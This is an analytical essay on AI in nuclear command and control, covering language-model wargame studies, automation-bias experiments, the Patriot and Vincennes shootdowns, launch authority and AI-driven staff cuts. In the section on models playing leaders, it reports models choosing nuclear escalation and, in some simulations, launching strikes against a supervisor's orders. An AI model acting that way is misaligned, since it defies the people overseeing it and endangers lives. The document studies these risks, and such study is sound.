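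In June 2026, Scharre and Depp wrote in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that nuclear AI was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. The Pentagon was concentrating on AI for conventional planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work, and had used it in the war with Iran. Scharre and Depp gave cybersecurity as an example of AI's use in nuclear command.

This separation between nuclear and other uses may not last. The Pentagon's 2022 strategy for Joint All-Domain Command and Control, a project to connect sensors and commanders across the armed forces, relies on AI to organize and analyze incoming information. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) point out in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that one of the strategy's five lines of effort aims to integrate nuclear command and control. The project was still far from finished in 2025, when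 congressional auditors recommended that the Pentagon create a framework to guide its investments and measure progress.

Little is publicly known about which missile warning systems use modern AI. AI already sorts intelligence for conventional operations, and some of that intelligence would probably reach a president in a nuclear crisis even if nobody had installed AI in the nuclear command system. The evidence is thinnest on option generation, because states keep secret whether they use AI to propose or rank nuclear strikes. They also keep secret what data such systems would use, how often the systems would be wrong, and what officers would see on their screens.

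### Language models playing leaders

Because little is publicly known about the real systems, researchers have tested commercial language models in invented crises. In 2024 Rivera and colleagues had five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, act as the leaders of different nations, while another model generated the consequences of their decisions. According to Fujimoto and Benz's summary of the results, all five escalated at the start, sometimes suddenly and unpredictably. Peaceful actions were more common than escalation, but most of the models took violent or nuclear action in rare cases.

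Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared language models with national security experts in a simulated conflict between the United States and China without nuclear options. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, describes the models as "significantly more aggressive" than the experts. Jensen and colleagues write more cautiously that the models' responses can be more aggressive. Both add that changes to the scenario affected the results.

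Payne's own experiment used much longer games. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led fictional nuclear superpowers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played once against itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in total. On every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next action, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from surrender to full strategic nuclear war.

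The table shows how often each model reached four levels of escalation. The percentages seem to be based on 14 appearances per model, counting both sides of its game against itself.

| Model | Nuclear signaling | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic strikes | Full strategic war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

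Full strategic war occurred only three times. Only Gemini chose it deliberately, once, on the fourth turn of a game about fear of a first strike. The other two came from a rule that simulated accidents by occasionally replacing a model's choice with a more escalatory one. In those games, GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other.

No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions or surrendering. The mildest action any of them took was "Return to Start Line," which made up 6.9 percent of choices. Opponents de-escalated after 25 percent of nuclear threats and attacks, and after 18 percent of those that reached the level of tactical nuclear use. Those opponents were also language models, so the figures are poor evidence of how a human leader would respond to a threat.

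The models' predictions are more relevant to judging an enemy's intentions. In games without a deadline, Claude's predictions missed by an average of 85 points on a scale where nuclear signaling was 125, tactical use 450 and full strategic war 1,000. This accuracy helped little when an opponent changed its behavior. In one game with a deadline, GPT-5.2 did exactly what it announced for five turns, using only conventional forces. Claude predicted that this would continue, but GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons. In another game, Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's repeated empty threats might hide preparations for a real strike, but it still predicted only a threat. An intelligence analyst can make the same mistake. A system's good record in quiet periods shows little about how well it will recognize a surprise attack.

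### Language models advising a state

Jensen and colleagues asked models to recommend an action to a state, which is closer to how a government might use them. Experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 about escalation and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers varied which country was deciding and added sentences that raised the pressure, producing 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered each prompt five times, for about 380,000 responses.

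In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, a conventional threat or attack, or a nuclear threat or attack. The share of nuclear recommendations ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM, both Chinese models. Almost all of these recommendations were threats. Each model recommended a nuclear attack in less than 2 percent of its responses, and Claude never recommended one.

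A model often gave a different answer when asked the same question again. All five runs produced the same answer on only 43 percent of escalation prompts. On 24 percent, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. DeepSeek did this on 42 percent.

The country being advised affected the models' recommendations more than the added pressure did. The models recommended nuclear options 31 percent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States. Some of that difference may reflect the countries' real policies. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible strategic strike raised DeepSeek's rate by 8.3 percentage points, GPT's by 4.2 and GLM's by 4.1, and did not significantly reduce the rate for any model. Jensen and colleagues also cite a study by Touchent in which some models recommended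 a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English.

### How much the rules explain

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 64 percent of its appearances in Payne's games, but recommended nuclear use in less than 2 percent of its answers in the benchmark.

Part of this gap arises because Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, and a model had to use nuclear weapons only once in a game to count. If the chance were the same and independent on every turn, about 6 percent per turn would produce 64 percent per game. The 6 percent rate is still at least three times the benchmark's.

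The rules probably explain much of the rest. A model makes one recommendation in a benchmark scenario, but in Payne's game it faces an opponent that keeps escalating. Every game also ended with a winner, which gave the models little reason to offer a concession. The instructions described one leader as unpredictable, and some scenarios included a warning that an opportunity might not come again, which Claude cited as a reason to press its advantage. A model's own tendencies are therefore hard to separate from its skill at playing an aggressive part.

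The rules cannot explain everything, however, because the models behaved differently under similar rules. In a scenario about the credibility of an alliance, Claude and Gemini escalated to threats of strategic nuclear strikes within 16 turns. When GPT-5.2 played the same scenario against itself, neither side went beyond nuclear signaling in 40 turns, although one was slowly losing territory.

Payne's most striking result is that GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against other models without a deadline but won six of eight with one, and escalated much further in the deadline games. If deadlines made no difference to winning, a split at least this lopsided would still occur about 6 percent of the time. The deadline games also used different scenarios, so, as Payne acknowledges, the design cannot fully isolate the effect of time pressure. He suggests, plausibly, that training from human feedback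 made GPT-5.2 restrained until defeat seemed certain, but nobody outside OpenAI can test this properly.

The results of both experiments may not apply to models released since, but newer models are not necessarily safer. In 2025 Xu and colleagues tested 12 models, including OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini, that were more recent than those in the study by Rivera and colleagues. Fujimoto and Benz report that better reasoning did not remove the risk, and that in some simulations models launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders.

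Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues gave people the same task, so their experiments cannot show that language models are worse than human advisers. Human experts might also disagree with one another or change their answers from one day to the next. The experiments are still good evidence that language models can give unstable and escalatory advice.

### How advice can steer a decision

A president can formally reject all of a machine's advice, but the software may already have influenced the decision by filtering the information the president sees.

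Suppose a system searches 2,000 intelligence reports in a crisis and shows the president's staff 20 about enemy troop movements. The staff could confirm that all 20 are accurate and still reach the wrong conclusion if the system left out reports that the movements belong to a planned exercise. RYAN had a similar problem because Moscow asked its officers for signs of war. To catch such an omission, someone needs access to the reports the system did not select and enough time to look at them.

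A list of options can steer a leader in the same way. In a six-minute conference, the president may never get to the fifth option. Other options may be missing from the list, as they were from SIOP-62. The benchmark's five choices for escalation left out consulting allies, making a conditional offer and asking for more information. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of prompts, the models chose it in 19 percent of escalation responses. In the arms control sample they chose it 14 times out of 24, and each time proposed cooperation with conditions attached. Most of the alternatives the models proposed across the whole sample were close to a listed option, but a leader might care a great deal about the conditions.

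A recommendation can also look more certain than it is. An officer who asks a language model once gets a single answer with reasons, and no sign that another run might produce a different one. It would help to repeat the question many times and show the spread of answers, or to reword it. But consistent answers are not necessarily accurate. Gemini, the most consistent model in the benchmark's escalation scenarios, also recommended nuclear use most often.

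Human advisers make this mistake too. In 1984 American intelligence agencies told President Reagan that they "believe strongly" that Soviet leaders did not see a genuine danger of imminent war. The Advisory Board thought the evidence had never justified such confidence. It recommended that analysts present several explanations on questions this important, with the probability of each and the risk of wrongly rejecting it.

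For example, analysts might see a 60 percent chance that Soviet warnings were propaganda, a 25 percent chance that they came from a power struggle, and a 15 percent chance that they expressed real fear. If wrongly dismissing either of the first two explanations would do 1 unit of harm and wrongly dismissing real fear would do 20, the expected harms of dismissing the three are 0.60, 0.25 and 3.0. Real fear is the least likely explanation, but the president should be most careful not to ignore it. He might postpone a provocative exercise even if he thought the warnings were probably propaganda.

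Software could prepare this kind of assessment quickly, and it might preserve a minority view that a committee would drop to reach agreement. It would still have to choose the explanations and estimate the numbers, so the president's staff would need to be able to change both and see the effect on the result. Neither Payne's games nor the benchmark tested whether people would do this, because neither required a person to decide whether to accept a model's advice.

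## Whether people reject a machine's wrong answer

Since the 1990s, psychologists have studied how people respond to a computer's advice, at first mostly in aviation. They distinguish two opposite mistakes. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine too readily. It leads to errors of commission, in which a person follows a wrong instruction despite contrary evidence, and errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the machine did not report it. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice when it is right.

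An officer in a warning center who accepts a false alarm despite blank radar screens makes an error of commission. One who overlooks signs of a real attack because the computer raises no alarm makes an error of omission. One who dismisses a true warning because he distrusts the computer shows algorithm aversion.

### An aid that was right 88 times in 100

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people who did a simulated flight task with and without a computer aid. A report to NASA, Skitka's *Automation*, appears to describe the same experiment in more detail. Eighty students used a joystick to follow a moving target while they watched four gauges and a map. They had to press the right button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marked point. Half had an aid that announced these events and recommended a response.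 The experimenters warned this half that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and map were always right.

Each student faced 100 events in a little over an hour. The aid failed to report six of them and gave a wrong instruction for another six.

| Events | Average handled correctly with the aid | Average handled correctly without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 for which the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
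| 6 that the aid did not report | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 for which the aid was wrong | 2.1 | About 6 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.4 of the six unreported events, compared with 0.2 for students without it. They also followed an average of 3.9 of the six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six. They made these errors even though they estimated that the aid reported only about 81 percent of events. It actually reported 94 percent.

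Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) said that the gap between the two groups should raise serious concern about cockpit design. But the students with the aid did better overall, because the aid was right so often. If they had kept behaving the same way, it would have improved their total score as long as it failed on fewer than about 20 percent of events.

That calculation counts all errors equally, which is reasonable for button presses in a simulator but not for nuclear warning, where thousands of correctly processed detections would not compensate for one false alarm that led a president to launch.

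### Why people do not check

The students who followed wrong instructions may have seen the gauges and trusted the computer more, or they may never have looked. To find out which, Skitka asked 70 other students to imagine flying a two-engine aircraft. The computer recommended shutting down the first engine, but the gauges showed the second was failing. In each of 18 versions, the students read how reliable the computer and the gauges were before they chose.

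They usually followed the more reliable source. On a scale from −1 for always following the gauges to +1 for always following the computer, they averaged 0.01. Since the bias disappeared when both sources were equally easy to see, Skitka concluded that people in the simulator had probably not checked the gauges. This evidence is indirect, because a written question is much easier than a flight task, but it is consistent with the many events that students missed when the aid did not report them.

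People fail to check a machine's answers partly because checking takes effort and usually finds nothing. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. Some or all of the benefit of a more accurate machine can therefore be lost because its users catch fewer of the remaining errors. Suppose, hypothetically, that an aid is wrong once in 100 cases and its users catch 80 percent of the errors. If engineers reduce the errors to one in 400 but users then catch only 20 percent, two errors in 1,000 cases get through both before and after the change. Nobody has measured this trade-off for a nuclear warning system.

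People may also feel that the machine shares the responsibility. Students who said the aid let them offload responsibility made more errors of both kinds, but they said so afterwards and may have been explaining their mistakes. Among pilots of aircraft with computerized cockpits, Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that those who felt accountable for their performance checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. However, accountability imposed by the experimenters made no significant difference.

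The pilots in that study also tended to remember seeing evidence that was not there. An officer who sincerely reports checking a second source may therefore be mistaken, so investigators should prefer recordings to his memory.

A third reason is lack of skill. A person who has rarely done a task without the computer may notice that an answer looks odd but lack the confidence to reject it. Doing the task by hand can preserve that confidence, but automation removes many of the chances to do so.

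Alberdi et al. (2009) warn that the word "over-reliance" can hide these differences and lead to the wrong remedy. For example, if a system is supposed to alert its users to problems, someone who assumes that nothing is wrong when there is no alert may be using it as the designers intended. Training users to be more vigilant might not help, because they would still have to watch for rare events without a prompt.

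### The preference for doing something

Errors of commission can also come from a preference for action. In another of Skitka's studies, 61 students imagined supervising a nuclear power plant. Either the computer or the gauges indicated that the reactor was overheating, while the other source showed nothing wrong. The students tended to choose a shutdown, whichever source indicated overheating. This preference was stronger when they read that failing to shut down an overheating reactor could release radioactivity.

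A similar study about a car produced a different result when stopping was dangerous. Students generally preferred to stop if one source reported engine trouble, but not if they would have to stop in an unsafe neighborhood.

A president who receives a missile warning faces terrible risks whether he launches or waits, so neither study is a basis for predicting what he would do. The reactor study is more relevant to protective measures early in an alarm, when doing nothing seems dangerous and acting seems to carry little risk. Officers in Omaha faced that choice in June 1980, when they ordered bomber crews to start their engines because of a faulty display.

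### Advice about friendly and enemy aircraft

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023, published in a journal in 2024), Horowitz and Kahn tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own armed forces or an enemy's. After five practice rounds, they did ten more, each with a limit of seven or ten seconds. In most of these ten, they gave an answer, received advice from an AI system or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The adviser was either "extensively" tested and trained or still in training. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right.

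People with the least background in AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20 percent of the time. The rate rose to 25 percent for people with somewhat more background and fell to 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this to mean that people who know nothing about AI are averse to it, those who know a little trust it too much, and those who know a lot use better judgment.

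The curve supports that interpretation less strongly than it seems to, because it shows how often people changed their answers, and some of those changes may have corrected mistakes. Among people who had done badly during practice, however, accuracy in deciding whether to accept the AI's corrections did rise with their background in AI, from about 50 percent to nearly 70 percent. But the sample included few real experts, since only 25 of its 9,016 members answered both questions about AI correctly.

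Skill at the task also affected how often people changed their answers after AI advice. Those who got every practice round wrong did so more than 25 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for those who got every round right. This supports the idea that competence helps people resist a machine, but it does not show whether they resisted when the machine was wrong.

### What the West Point experiment measured

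In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the United States Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They measured errors only in the easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice themselves.

| | Cadets | Civilians |
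|---|---|---|
| Trials counted | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong AI advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Counted as rejecting correct AI advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Modeled rate of following AI advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The percentages in the second and last rows differ because they have different denominators. The 3.9 and 9.0 percent are shares of all the trials counted, including those in which the AI was right. The 8.3 and 18.2 percent cover only trials in which the AI was wrong, so they better measure how often a wrong answer misled someone. They are roughly twice as large because about half of the advice was wrong. The model also adjusts for differences such as age, sex and performance in practice.

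The 45 percent figure for rejecting correct advice is harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues say they counted only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but their totals are too large for that. Each participant had five easy rounds, and four of the nine conditions included AI advice, so 236 cadets would produce about 524 trials with advice and 702 civilians about 1,560. The totals in the table are close to those numbers, which suggests they include trials in which the participant and the AI agreed from the start.

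If so, many of the apparent rejections came from people who already had the right answer and kept it, and the figure greatly overstates algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge a related problem, that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from people's confidence in their own first answers.

The finding that wrong advice misled cadets less often than civilians is better supported, and the measure may even understate the difference. There were only two possible answers, so wrong advice could make someone switch to a mistake only if their first answer was right. Cadets got 77 percent of the practice rounds right and civilians got 52 percent, so cadets probably gave more correct first answers that wrong advice could change.

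Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI may explain the cadets' advantage, but caution that they cannot prove it. Their model gives little support to the part about AI, since background in AI did not significantly predict who followed wrong advice. Practice performance did not either, but being a cadet did. The difference could come from military training, the kind of people West Point selects, or taking the test for course credit in 2025 rather than in a public survey in 2022.

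### Patriot in 2003

On the night of March 22–23, 2003, an American Patriot air-defense missile destroyed a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both crew members. The Patriot's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and the display showed it coming straight at the battery. The Patriot crew requested an electronic identification signal from the aircraft, received no reply and fired.

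The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the Royal Air Force inquiry, explains why a wrong classification led so easily to a launch. The Patriot's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles covered models from all over the world, and a Tornado descending to land met those criteria. The Army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, but had not focused on recognizing false alarms. This crew had about a minute to decide. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

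They also had little other information. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they relied on a radio relay through another battery and could not see the wider air picture. They lacked the codes for one kind of identification signal, and the Tornado's equipment for another had most likely lost power without warning the aircrew.

American investigators concluded that the Patriot crew had fired in perceived self-defense and within the rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Less than two weeks after that crew fired, another Patriot killed the American pilot Nathan White as he returned to the aircraft carrier Kitty Hawk. The Register (2004) discussed both incidents.

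*The Critical Human Element in the Machine Age of Warfare* (Kania 2018) attributes both shootdowns to naive trust and poor preparation. That is a fair judgment of the system as a whole, but it blames the crew's psychology too much for the Tornado's loss. Automation bias means ignoring available evidence against the machine, and this crew had very little. The Army had also taught them to trust the system. As Kahn and colleagues point out, if an organization's procedures instruct people to trust a machine more than its accuracy justifies, the mistake is the organization's.

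### The Vincennes in 1988

On July 3, 1988, the American cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system combined radar tracks and identification signals on its displays.

Published accounts of the computer's role contradict each other. Kania writes that Aegis misidentified the airliner as a fighter and that the crew trusted it too much. Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis correctly identified it as civilian and that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the information.

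The Navy's 1988 inquiry is closer to the second account. The ship's recorded data showed the airliner climbing and sending a civilian code, while men in the control room reported a descending fighter. But the crew had to read and combine these data themselves, and Kania blames the complicated user interface for part of the error. If they misread the display or saw what they expected to see, they were not rejecting the computer's data out of distrust. The crew of the Vincennes therefore overrode correct data, but this is not a clear example of algorithm aversion.

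The two cases call for different remedies. The Patriot crew needed more time and another source of information. The Vincennes already had the correct information on board, but its crew needed a display that made the airliner's climb obvious and someone able to challenge the reports that it was descending. A rule that crews should trust the computer less might have saved the Tornado but would not have helped the airliner.

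### How far this applies to nuclear command

None of these experiments reproduced the conditions of nuclear command. The participants risked only a poor score, and almost all were students, cadets, pilots or members of the public. No study has tested senior nuclear commanders or national leaders with real lives at stake.

The machines in the experiments also failed far more often than real warning systems do. Skitka's aid made an error every five or six minutes, and the AI in the aircraft test was wrong half the time. A warning officer may work for years without seeing a false report of a mass attack. Such rare errors would be very difficult to reproduce in a laboratory, because researchers would have to keep people at a screen for months to observe a single decision.

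Every warning of a nuclear attack so far has been false, which gives officers good reason to doubt the next one. But warning systems have always been right when they reported no attack, so the finding about steadily accurate aids applies to those reports. Long experience might therefore make officers less likely to believe a false alarm and more likely to miss an attack that the system did not detect. Intelligence software, by contrast, may be useful and accurate every day, and people may stop checking it.

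The false alarms that officers rejected between 1979 and 1983 involved real warning crews, but there were too few to estimate an error rate.

A president would also probably hear the machine's answer from a general. In the aircraft test, people changed their answers most often when the advice came from a human analyst with extensive testing and training. A computer's mistake might therefore be harder to reject once an experienced officer has repeated it, but no experiment has tested this.

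### Which measures reduced the errors

Skitka tested several remedies in a second simulator experiment with 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. Some were told that they could check the aid's instructions, and others that they had to. A third group was told to check and was also given an explanation of automation bias and the two kinds of error. Half of the crews also saw the word "Verify" with every instruction from the aid.

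| Measure | Errors of commission | Errors of omission |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining automation bias | Fell from 3.84 to 2.59 out of 6 | No significant effect |
| Ordering people to check | 3.31 out of 6, no significant reduction | No significant effect |
| Showing "Verify" on the screen | No significant effect | No significant effect |
| Adding a second crew member | No significant effect | No significant effect |

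Students who had the problem explained to them made about a third fewer errors of commission, but they still followed more than 40 percent of the wrong instructions. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported the same pattern in a journal article on one- and two-person crews. The explanation probably worked because it gave students a reason to check the gauges when an instruction arrived. They had no such prompt when the aid missed an event.

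The second crew member's failure is more surprising. Crews missed about 31 percent of the unreported events on average. If two people each missed 31 percent independently, both would miss only about 10 percent. But the second person was not an independent check, because both people watched the same display and the co-pilot also had 75 multiplication problems to solve. A second officer might do better with a separate source of information and no other task, but this experiment did not test that.

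The best evidence for changing the display comes from Skitka's written scenarios, where people showed no overall preference for the computer once they could see both sources and their reliability. Displaying this information should reduce errors of commission when the sources disagree. It would not help with an attack that neither source detected, and nobody has measured its effect in a working command center. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which also favors designs that make people verify a machine's output themselves. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust.

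Teaching people to doubt a machine may worsen algorithm aversion, so reducing that aversion is a separate problem. One clue to avoiding this is that the cadets changed their answers 8.5 percent of the time when the adviser, human or AI, had been extensively tested, and 4.6 percent when it was still in training. Comparable civilians changed theirs at almost the same rate in both cases. Honest information about testing might therefore help trained officers decide when to trust a system, although engineers cannot test a nuclear warning system against a real mass attack.

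## How automation leaves fewer people able to object

The experiments on automation bias put one or two people in front of a screen. A nuclear order passes through more people, any of whom might notice a mistake, ask a question or refuse. How much protection this gives depends on how many people must act on the order and what they know when they receive it.

### Whose action an American launch order needs

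President Truman did not issue the order to use the first atomic bombs. The Secretary of War and the Army's chief of staff approved the July 1945 directive, according to Knight-Boyle (2025) in *All the King's Weapons*. On August 10, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, Truman barred further atomic bombing without his explicit authority. The National Security Council made presidential control official policy in 1948. No statute specifies who may order nuclear use, and the historian Wellerstein (2019) argues in *NC3 Decision Making* that officials worked out the legal justifications for sole authority after the fact.

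The president may consult anyone before ordering a nuclear launch, but he needs nobody's agreement. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2020), neither his military advisers nor Congress has to agree, and the advisers must pass the order on.

To give an order, the president identifies himself with a code from a card called the "biscuit." Officers at the Pentagon's command center check the code and turn his order into a message of about 150 characters containing the plan, the launch time and the codes that unlock the missiles. Launch crews compare the message with a sealed card from their safe.

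| Step | Whose action it needs | What they can check |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing an option | The president | What his advisers and their screens tell him |
| Verifying and sending the order | Officers at the command center or its backup | The president's identity and the warning data |
| Firing a squadron of 50 silo missiles | Two crews of two officers, out of five crews | That the codes match |
| Firing a submarine's missiles | Reportedly four officers | That the codes match |

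Under the two-person rule, no officer can launch a missile alone. In a silo squadron, both members of a crew must turn their keys at the same time to cast one launch vote. A launch takes votes from two crews, so a rogue crew cannot launch missiles by itself.

The low threshold also works against refusal. Three of the five crews could decline to turn their keys and the missiles would still fly. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each officer independently refuses with probability 0.2. A crew then votes with probability 0.8², or 0.64, and

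probability of launch = 1 − 0.36⁵ − 5 × 0.64 × 0.36⁴ ≈ 0.94

Even if every officer were as likely to refuse as to obey, the missiles would launch 37 percent of the time. The designers had a good reason to make the system work without three of its crews, since an attack might destroy several launch centers before the order arrived. But this also means the missiles can launch when three crews refuse on grounds of conscience.

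### Second signatures in Russia and China

Russia reportedly requires more than one senior official to authorize a nuclear strike. Its president, defense minister and chief of the General Staff each have a briefcase for this purpose, and Wellerstein believes at least two of the three must give authorization. Nobody outside Russia seems to know whether the president has to be one of them. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Whose Finger Is on the Button?* (2017) also describes a system designed to stop one person from ordering a launch, but leaves uncertain whether all three must authorize it. The other two officials owe their jobs to the president, so their consent may be less independent than the design suggests.

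In China, as Wellerstein understands it, the heads of two committees must both authorize nuclear use. The same man heads both committees, so no second person has to agree. Israel reportedly avoids this problem by giving the second authorizing role to another minister whenever the prime minister is also the defense minister.

Automation can produce a similar result without anyone combining two jobs. If two officials must agree but both rely on the same software's assessment, their approvals may not be independent judgments.

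### The right to refuse and the chance to do it

American servicemembers have a legal duty to disobey unlawful orders, but in practice the law encourages officers who doubt an order to obey it. According to Brookings' *Reference Sheet on Nuclear Command and Control*, the military's legal manual lets officers infer that an order is lawful unless it is "patently illegal." Obeying usually protects them from punishment, while disobeying a lawful command in wartime can be punished by death.

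Launch crews can confirm that an order is genuine but cannot check why it was given. Knight-Boyle therefore concludes that only senior officers at the command center and the head of Strategic Command, which now runs the nuclear forces, could realistically recognize an unlawful order.

General Robert Kehler, a former head of U.S. Strategic Command, said that if the president had given him an unexplained order, he would have asked what was happening and why they were discussing nuclear weapons at all. That seems a fairly good safeguard against a president who decides to start a war when there is no crisis. It is much weaker during an attack, when there may be no time for questions, or during a war, when a reckless order can look reasonable. Greg Weaver, a former Joint Staff official, was not very worried about an unprovoked launch, but he said there was little protection against a president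 "being erratic in a war."

Major Harold Hering's case shows that an officer can have the right to refuse an order without having a chance to use it. In 1973, after several tours in Vietnam with the Air Force's rescue service, Hering was training to become a missile launch officer when he asked how he could know that a launch order was lawful and came from a sane president. According to Slate's *An Unsung Hero of the Nuclear Age* (2011), the Air Force removed him from the class and said the answer was beyond his "need to know." Hering replied that he did need to know, "because I am a human being." An Air Force panel recommended his discharge, and after two years of appeals he left the service and became a truck driver.

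The Air Force treated him badly, but it had a practical point. To judge an order, a crew would need the warning data, the president's reasons and time to consider both, and a system built for launch within minutes provides none of these. Wellerstein thinks most people would agree that the officer in the silo should not make this judgment. He asks who should, and why the government does not make that person's veto official. He thinks an unwritten veto may be the worst arrangement, because nobody can tell in advance whether it will work.

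The best-known example of an unwritten veto is poorly documented. In the summer of 1974, as the Watergate scandal brought down President Nixon, Secretary of Defense James Schlesinger reportedly told the military to check any unusual presidential order with him or Kissinger before carrying it out. Knight-Boyle treats the story as established, and the Pentagon's OSD Historical Office writes that Schlesinger made sure Nixon gave the military no improper orders.

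The Washington Post reported on August 22, 1974, as quoted by Pearls and Irritations, that Schlesinger and the Joint Chiefs had watched for orders "outside the normal chain of command." That is a narrower claim than saying they could veto nuclear orders that came through the chain. The historian Gil Troy suspects that Schlesinger leaked the story himself, and later versions differ on whom officers were supposed to consult. According to an account on History News Network, no evidence apart from Schlesinger's remarks has emerged that Nixon or his staff considered using the military to save his presidency. Schlesinger probably did say something of the kind, but his exact words are uncertain, and commanders might not have followed them.

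General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, gave similar instructions at the end of President Trump's first term. According to a book by Bob Woodward and Robert Costa, described in The Japan Times (2021), he told senior officers to consult him before carrying out any order to attack, and had each of them agree aloud. Knight-Boyle points out that officers did not have to obey either man's instructions, and that neither could necessarily have stopped a launch after hearing of it.

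Both instructions depended on someone between the president and the missiles who could pick up a telephone. If software carried the order directly to the missiles, nobody would be there to receive one.

### A targeting staff of 2,000, then of 20

There is no public evidence that the United States has removed people from the steps that follow a president's nuclear order. The clearest measured case of automation reducing a staff comes from conventional war. The Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir built for the American military, combines data from many sensors and uses machine learning to help identify targets. Kahn and colleagues, citing a 2024 study by Probasco, report that 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven, matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

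The comparison is striking but rough. Sensors, communications and weapons all improved over those two decades, so Maven does not account for the whole reduction. Kahn and colleagues also report that the time needed for accurate targeting fell by a factor of 100. This is also the ratio between the two staff sizes, so somebody may have confused the two figures.

A smaller staff could make an objection much less likely. Suppose each person independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of noticing that a particular target is wrong and speaking up. With 2,000 people, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or 86 percent. With 20 people, it is 2 percent. For a staff of 20 to reach 86 percent, each person would need a chance of nearly 1 in 10.

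Kahn and colleagues describe the 2,000 as support staff. Many of them probably handled one narrow task and never saw the whole case for a strike, and they were not independent of one another. An officer who can call up all the evidence on one screen may catch mistakes that a clerk with one photograph could not. Cutting staff is most dangerous where the people who remain see only the software's conclusion.

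In the 2026 war with Iran, the American command for the Middle East reportedly used Maven extensively. Kahn and colleagues, citing press reporting by Manson, say that information reached senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days, which helped the United States attack thousands of targets in a short time. According to Arab News, Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign, confirmed the use of advanced AI tools without naming them and said that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot."

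Cooper's statement may be accurate and still reveal little about how closely anyone examined a target. If 20 people working 12 hours each process 1,000 targets in a day, each target gets about 14 minutes of one person's attention. With 2,000 people, each would get 24 hours. These numbers are invented, because the military has not published how many people reviewed each target in Iran or how often they rejected one. The rejection rate would be the most useful figure, because if reviewers rejected almost nothing, either the software was extremely accurate or the review was a formality.

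During the war, an American strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed at least 168 people, most of them children. As of September 2026, the United States had not disclosed whether AI played any part. Software might have proposed the school as a target, a person might have taken it from an old list, or a weapon aimed at something else might have hit it. Each would call for a different remedy. Because the cause has not been disclosed, the strike is not yet evidence for or against AI targeting, but it does show how hard it can be for outsiders to learn, even months later, who or what chose a target.

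### What similar cuts would remove from nuclear command

A comparable reduction in nuclear command would first affect analysts. In June 1980, officers in Omaha doubted what their display showed and telephoned NORAD. With a smaller staff, fewer people could make or answer such a call.

Automation would next displace staff who can slow a decision down. Strategic Command can prepare a new, small strike option during a crisis, but lawyers and planners there, in the Secretary of Defense's office and on the Joint Staff all review it before it reaches the president. According to Kehler, the command has tried for decades to shorten this kind of planning. If software could draft an option in seconds, the reviews would become the slowest part of the process and so the obvious part to cut. Cutting them would remove the lawyers, who may be the only people involved whose job is to ask whether the strike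 should be an option at all.

Launch crews would be the last people that automation replaced. A president's order to fire silo missiles still requires at least four officers per squadron to turn their keys, and only a system that launched by itself would do without them.

### Who decides instead

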